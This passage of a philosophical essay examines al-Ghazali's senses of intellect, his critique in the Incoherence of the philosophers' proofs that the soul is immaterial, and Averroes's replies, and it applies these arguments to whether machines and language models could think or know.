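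In their conclusion they compare AI to the three conditions of the soul. AI built to maximise profit regardless of the harm to society resembles the soul that commands to evil, while AI that serves noble purposes resembles the tranquil soul. They say machine learning can be considered a manifestation of the blaming soul because it learns from data and keeps improving its performance.

This last comparison confuses improvement with remorse. To reproach its owner, the blaming soul has to recognise a fault as its own and mind about it. Machine learning usually involves adjusting a system's internal numbers so that it scores better on some measure. A fraudster can train a model this way to write more convincing scam letters, and nothing in the process resembles guilt. Conversely, a man may reproach himself for his temper for thirty years without improving. The comparison also conflicts with the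 rest of the article, since Ningrum and colleagues say that the blaming soul has a sense of guilt and that AI is not conscious. The other two comparisons seem to be about the people who build and use AI, because the greedy or noble purposes are theirs.

Popova (2020), in *Islamic Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, compares methods of training machines with Islamic theories of knowledge. She associates supervised learning, where people label the data in advance, with the philosophers' confidence in formal logic. She links the theologians of al-Ghazali's school and the Sufis with systems that find patterns on their own but whose results still need human judgment. Al-Ghazali appears only briefly, mainly as someone who questioned the philosophers' right to impose their judgments on everyone else. Popova asks how people should treat a machine's output, and her advice would be sensible whether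 or not the machine had an intellect.

### Which senses could a machine meet?

Knowledge from experience is the easiest of al-Ghazali's four senses of intellect for a machine to satisfy by function alone. He says people differ in it by how often they are right and how quickly they understand. One can measure how often and how quickly a machine is right without considering what it is made of. Ningrum and colleagues would have done better to compare machine learning with this sense of intellect.

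A machine can also behave as if it had self-evident knowledge. A program can rule out one person being in two places at once, and a proof checker rejects any step that breaks the rules of logic. But al-Ghazali says that a child *discerns* what is impossible, and anyone who thinks discerning requires awareness will say that the program merely follows the rule.

Self-restraint is harder to attribute to a machine. A chess program may give up its queen for an advantage many moves later, so machines can act on a forecast. Al-Ghazali, however, means overcoming an appetite. He adds that when one man resists more easily than another only because his appetite is weaker, the difference has nothing to do with intellect. A program with no appetites would be the extreme case, so to credit a machine with this kind of intellect, one would first have to show that it wants something.

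The innate capacity is the most difficult case, because al-Ghazali describes it partly by what it does and partly by what it is. He says it prepares someone to understand the theoretical sciences, and if finding a proof counts as understanding, the new proofs are good evidence that some models have such a capacity. But he also likens it to a light in the heart, and no test of performance could show whether a machine has that. Al-Ghazali does judge the strength of the capacity by performance when he compares people, but he already assumes that they have hearts. He argues that people must differ in the capacity, since some students need long explanations and others respond to the slightest hint.

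Al-Ghazali derives the other three senses of intellect from the capacity, so a follower of his could say that a machine without it has only an imitation of experience or of self-evident knowledge. The follower would then have to explain how he knows the capacity is missing, because he could not infer this from the machine's performance.

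## Whether matter could think, according to the Incoherence of the Philosophers

A proof that nothing made of matter can understand would show that no machine can. Ibn Sina and his followers thought they could prove that the human soul, which has the capacity to understand, is not made of matter. In the eighteenth discussion of the *Incoherence* (*Tahafut al-Falasifa*), al-Ghazali examines ten of their proofs and argues that none is a demonstration.

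### What al-Ghazali disputes

The philosophers held that the soul is a substance that exists in its own right, takes up no space, and is neither a body nor imprinted on one. Al-Ghazali does not doubt that God could create such a soul and denies that religion contradicts the idea. In Sabih Ahmad Kamali's 1963 translation, he promises to show later that "religion lends its support to this view". He objects only to the claim that reason can establish the view without revelation.

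The Andalusian philosopher Ibn Rushd (Averroes, 1126–1198) quotes al-Ghazali at length in his reply, *Tahafut al-Tahafut* (*The Incoherence of the Incoherence*). In Simon van den Bergh's translation of the reply, al-Ghazali says only that religion will perhaps turn out to support the view. With or without the "perhaps", he is criticising the proofs, not their conclusion.

Al-Ghazali also accepts the philosophers' account of the inner powers in the brain, which resembles his own in the *Revival*. One of these powers, the estimative faculty, perceives things that have no colour or shape, such as a wolf's hostility. Physicians knew where these faculties were because damage to a part of the brain disturbed them. He says that religion does not require anyone to deny such observations.

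Muslim writers on AI mostly borrow al-Ghazali's account of the heart or the soul, as Ningrum and colleagues do, and few if any apply the *Incoherence* to machines. Al-Ghazali was writing about people and animals. The consequences for machines are therefore inferences from his text, not anyone's published view.

### The goat and the wolf

The first proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Whatever exists in a divisible body is itself divisible, as the colour of a cloth is.
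2. Every body is divisible.
3. Some knowledge is indivisible.
4. Therefore the bearer of this knowledge is not a body.

In support of the third step, the philosophers said that complex knowledge may consist of simpler pieces, but that the division must stop at simple ideas, because nobody can forget just part of a simple idea.

Many theologians believed in atoms that take up space but have no parts, and knowledge might exist in one of those. Al-Ghazali mentions this reply without pressing it. One of the philosophers' geometrical arguments against such atoms was that an atom lying between two others must touch them with two different sides, and so must have parts. Al-Ghazali adds that the atom would have to contain will and the power to act, yet the power to write is in the hand.

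Al-Ghazali prefers the philosophers' own example of a goat that meets a wolf. The goat sees the wolf's colour and shape, and also perceives that the wolf is hostile. Hostility has no parts, and the philosophers agree that the goat's soul is bodily and dies with the goat. So, on their own account, an indivisible perception exists in a divisible body.

Al-Ghazali thinks it doesn't help the philosophers that they could answer that the goat perceives only this wolf's hostility, whereas the intellect grasps hostility as such. If the perception of this wolf's hostility were spread over an organ, each part would perceive either a fraction of the hostility, which makes no sense, or all of it, in which case the goat would perceive it many times over. The philosophers must give up either their proof or their explanation of the goat's perception.

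Al-Ghazali suspects that the mistake lies in comparing knowledge with colour. Knowledge may belong to a body in some other way, and nobody knows all the ways an attribute can belong to a thing. Hennig, in *Al-Ghazālī on the Incoherence of "Substance"*, takes the point to be that a universal can exist in a brain without the brain being an instance of it. A brain that thinks of roundness, for example, need not be round. A spam filter offers a similar example. If its chip were sawn in half, neither half would hold half of its classification of a message. That single classification depends on something with many parts, even if the filter doesn't understand the message.

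In their second proof, the philosophers drop the word "imprinted" and ask how knowledge is related to the parts of the body. It must be related to all of them, to some or to none, and they find each absurd. Al-Ghazali again answers with the example of the goat.

Moad (2010), in *On the First and Second Proofs of the Eighteenth Discussion*, judges the objection sound but points out that the philosophers could keep the proof and revise their theory of perception. They might say that the goat never perceives hostility and only reacts to a shape and a smell. Al-Ghazali does not say which of the two they should give up, because he only wants to show the contradiction. Moad thinks al-Ghazali is also hinting at a deeper puzzle about how a single thing can be related to something with many parts. The puzzle arises for an immaterial soul as much as for a soul that is an atom, so if Moad is right,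 denying that matter thinks is not enough to avoid it.

Averroes replies that an attribute can be divisible along with its body in two ways. Each part of a white thing is white in the same sense as the whole. The power of sight does not split up like this, but it varies with the body, since it is weaker in a sick eye than in a healthy one. Averroes says universals are divisible in neither way and accuses al-Ghazali of confusing the two. Presumably the goat's perception is like sight, since a sick goat might notice the wolf less keenly. But a tired student also has a weaker grasp of geometry. Averroes needs to show that what the student grasps is more than a particular state of his mind, and only the tenth proof tries to do so.

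### Knowing oneself and one's organ

In their fifth proof, the philosophers argue that the intellect does not work through a bodily organ because it knows itself, whereas the eye does not see its own seeing and the ear does not hear its own hearing. Al-Ghazali answers that God could make sight see itself by departing from the usual course of nature. His other answer, which he considers stronger, is that the intellect might be one more bodily sense, different from the rest in that it perceives itself. The senses already differ from one another, since touch needs contact with its object and sight needs distance, which is why a man with his eyes shut cannot see the colour of his eyelids.

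The sixth proof is that the eye cannot see itself, whereas the intellect can know about the brain and the heart, so neither of these can be its organ. Al-Ghazali replies that people see many animals move the lower jaw when eating and conclude that all animals do, but the crocodile moves its upper jaw. Likewise, the intellect may be able to perceive its own organ even though the five senses cannot perceive theirs. Al-Ghazali was wrong about crocodiles, whose upper jaw is part of the skull, but he was right that a few cases cannot establish a rule for all bodies.

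The philosophers also argued from self-awareness that the intellect is not in the brain. They said that a man is always aware of himself, so if his intellect were in his brain, he would be aware of his brain either always or never. But people are unaware of the brain until they hear of it or learn about it from anatomy. Al-Ghazali replies that people are always aware of themselves as bodies, though only vaguely. Everyone knows that he smells with something nearer to the inside of his nose than to his ear, without knowing what the organ looks like. A man also feels that his self is nearer to his heart than to his feet, since he can imagine surviving without feet but not without a heart.

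Averroes concedes a good deal here. He calls this further argument silly and denies that philosophers use it. He maintains that there are only five senses, which preserves the rule that no sense perceives itself, but he admits that other faculties also perceive. His own argument is that nothing with parts can think about itself, because it would be thinking with only a part of itself. He grants that this is not a proof without the conclusions that ought to come before it. His argument also seems to require that self-knowledge be complete, and most self-knowledge is not. A man can notice that he is angry without thinking about the whole of himself.

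### Faruque and the self-presence of consciousness

Muhammad Faruque, who teaches Islamic philosophy at the University of Cincinnati, bases an argument about AI on self-awareness. Faruque (2022), in *AI versus Human Consciousness*, draws on Islamic philosophy in general and does not discuss al-Ghazali. His main argument is this:

1. Consciousness is always the subject that knows, and it is present to itself without first becoming an object of thought.
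2. Whatever scientists study or copy is an object for someone's consciousness.
3. Therefore anything they copy from the brain into a machine is an image of consciousness, not consciousness itself.
4. Therefore no machine can have human-level consciousness.

Faruque believes that looking inward does not help, because people who do so find only a representation, not the consciousness that is doing the looking. He also criticises John Searle for treating consciousness as something that starts when people wake and stops in dreamless sleep. Faruque holds that a non-reflective awareness underlies both states and that scientific instruments cannot reach it.

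Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't follow, because a machine could become conscious without its engineers copying consciousness into it. Parents have conscious children without first grasping consciousness as an object. Faruque might answer that a child's consciousness comes from God. Al-Ghazali says something close to this in the seventeenth discussion, where he denies that a father is the agent of his son's life, sight or hearing. But then engineers would not have to be the agents of a machine's consciousness either, and it would be up to God whether the machine became conscious.

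Al-Ghazali's reply to the fifth proof also applies here. Consciousness may differ from everything else that bodies do because it is present to itself, but it could still be something a body does. Faruque also writes that even "so-called inanimate objects" are alive and conscious in varying degrees. On that view, a computer would already have some consciousness, and he would have to explain why it could not have more.

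### One hand and every hand

The philosophers' tenth proof is the closest to current arguments about AI. When someone understands what a human being is, he leaves out any particular height, colour or place, so what he understands has no size or location. This cannot come from the individual people he has seen, who all have both, so it must come from the intellect. The philosophers conclude that the intellect has no size or location either.

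Al-Ghazali denies that the intellect contains universals as the philosophers understand them. He says that everything in the intellect was first in the senses. The senses take in a thing as a whole and the intellect then separates its features, but each separated feature is still a particular form in a particular mind. Someone who sees a hand acquires a form of a palm that divides into fingers with nails at the ends. If he then sees a smaller, darker hand, he acquires a new size and colour but no new form of a hand, because the old one fits. The form is universal only in the sense that it has the same relation to every hand. The imagination, which the philosophers themselves consider bodily, also reuses forms in this way. A man who has seen water gets no new form from seeing more water, though he would get one from seeing blood.

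Averroes thinks this abolishes the difference between sensing and understanding. He also notices that the proof may establish too much, because if what the intellect grasps is the same in everyone, and the intellect must be like what it grasps, then Zayd and Amr appear to share a single soul. Al-Ghazali objects in the next discussion that Amr would then know whatever Zayd knows. Averroes calls the proof strong for the intellect but says the case of the soul needs more thought.

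Al-Ghazali's account is more convincing for hands than for prime numbers, because nobody has seen a prime number. The form of a hand also fits a glove or a statue's hand, so he should say more about what makes it a form of hands. These are serious gaps in a theory of concepts, but his account can defeat a demonstration just by being possible.

This matters to Harris and Azlan, who infer that the intellect is spiritual partly from its grasp of universals. A program trained on photographs can recognise a hand whose size and colour appeared in none of them. By al-Ghazali's account, something in its circuits functions partly as a universal does. Whether the program understands what a hand is remains open, and Harris and Azlan cannot settle that question by arguing that only a spiritual thing could contain a universal. They can still base their claim that the human intellect is spiritual on revelation.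 Al-Ghazali would have little reason to object, since he criticised the philosophers for thinking that they could do without revelation.

### What the replies leave standing

Apart from the second proof, the philosophers argue that the whole man knows, not a part of him. They also argue that if knowledge were located in the brain, knowledge and ignorance of the same thing could exist there side by side. Two other proofs contrast the intellect with the body: hard thinking strengthens the intellect while a dazzling light weakens the eye, and the intellect often improves after forty, when the body declines. The last is that a person remains the same while food replaces the matter of his body. Averroes accepts al-Ghazali's objections to the arguments about ignorance and food.

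These replies show at most that reason cannot rule out thinking matter. Al-Ghazali even grants that the philosophers' first proof raises "a strong presumption of probability". A critic of AI could therefore use the proofs as reasons to doubt that a machine thinks, but not as demonstrations that it does not. He would also have to say how strong the doubt is, without help from al-Ghazali.

The replies also concern living bodies. Someone could accept that a brain might think and still deny that a computer could, because a computer is not alive.

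### Could God make a stone know?

Al-Ghazali discusses lifeless things in the seventeenth discussion, which is about cause and effect. He argues that people observe only that cotton burns when it touches fire, not that the fire makes it burn, and that God could keep the cotton from burning. His opponents object by asking whether God, if he can do anything that involves no contradiction, could also create will without knowledge, or knowledge without life.

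Al-Ghazali answers that will without knowledge is a contradiction, because to will something is to seek what one knows. He argues similarly that a lifeless thing ("inorganic matter" in Kamali's translation) cannot have knowledge, because people use the term to mean something without cognition. If God created cognition in a stone, people could no longer call it lifeless in that sense. If the stone still perceived nothing, what God had created in it would not be knowledge.

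Al-Ghazali defines a lifeless thing as one that knows nothing, so a stone cannot know something while it is lifeless. But it could gain knowledge and stop being lifeless, as a bachelor can marry and stop being a bachelor. In the same discussion, al-Ghazali says that earth turns into plants, which animals eat and turn into blood and then semen, from which another animal grows. He sees no reason why God could not take matter through all these stages in an instant, and he explains in this way how a rod could become a serpent. By the same reasoning, God could give a machine life and knowledge, and people would then have to stop calling it lifeless. So no one can argue that a machine knows nothing because it is lifeless, since on al-Ghazali's definition they would have to find out that it knows nothing before calling it lifeless.

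Al-Ghazali does not think people should expect such things. His opponents say that if he were right, a man who had left a book at home would have to wonder whether it had turned into a horse and was fouling his library. He replies that God also creates in people the knowledge that he will not do this, and that long repetition fixes the usual course of events in their minds. A believer might be equally sure that his laptop knows nothing, but he would have less experience to go on than he has with books, because nobody has yet lived a lifetime with machines that hold conversations.

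Averroes disagrees about what knowledge requires. He says the philosophers believed that a living thing needs the right shape, and that the hand is the organ with which the intellect writes and practises the other arts. An intellect in a lifeless thing would have no way to do its work, like warmth that warmed nothing. This is a reasonable objection to an intelligent stone, but a poor one to an intelligent computer, because a computer can write. Averroes also reports that the theologians thought a human soul could exist in earth without any of the usual stages, and that the philosophers denied it. Both sides called their view self-evident, but he says that neither had any proof and tells the reader to consult his own heart.

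### The dead man who writes

The opponents in the seventeenth discussion also imagine that God makes a dead man sit up with his eyes open and moves his hand so that he writes a book. The man sees nothing and has no life or power. If this could happen, they say, orderly action would no longer be a sign that the agent knows what he is doing.

Al-Ghazali agrees that a dead man could be made to write, although this would break the usual course of nature. He argues that we could still infer knowledge from order, because the agent is God, who arranges the writing, performs it through the dead man and knows its content. Coherent writing is therefore evidence of a knower, but the knower may not be the person whose hand produces it.

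Al-Ghazali then explains how people recognise power in one another. Each person notices in himself the difference between moving his hand and shivering. When he sees someone else make many coherent movements, he comes to know that the other person has power over them too. Al-Ghazali says God creates this knowledge and that it depends on the regular course of events. It does not prove that such movements would be impossible without that power.

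If a language model writes a good letter of condolence, the letter is evidence of knowledge, but that knowledge might belong to the people whose letters the engineers used to train the model. The comparison with the dead man is imperfect because God chooses every stroke of the dead man's pen, while no engineer chooses the words of the letter. In the recent mathematical proofs, the models also produced ideas that their makers did not have.

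Al-Ghazali would say that God chooses the model's words. But he also thinks that God brings about every stroke of a living man's pen, so God's action doesn't distinguish the living writer from the dead one. They differ because God has created life, power and knowledge in only one of them, and nobody could discover this from the page. So neither the letter's coherence nor the role of God or the engineers in producing it proves whether the model knows anything. A reader judging another person can start from his own experience of writing, but he has never been a language model, so al-Ghazali's way of recognising power in others gives him much less evidence about one.
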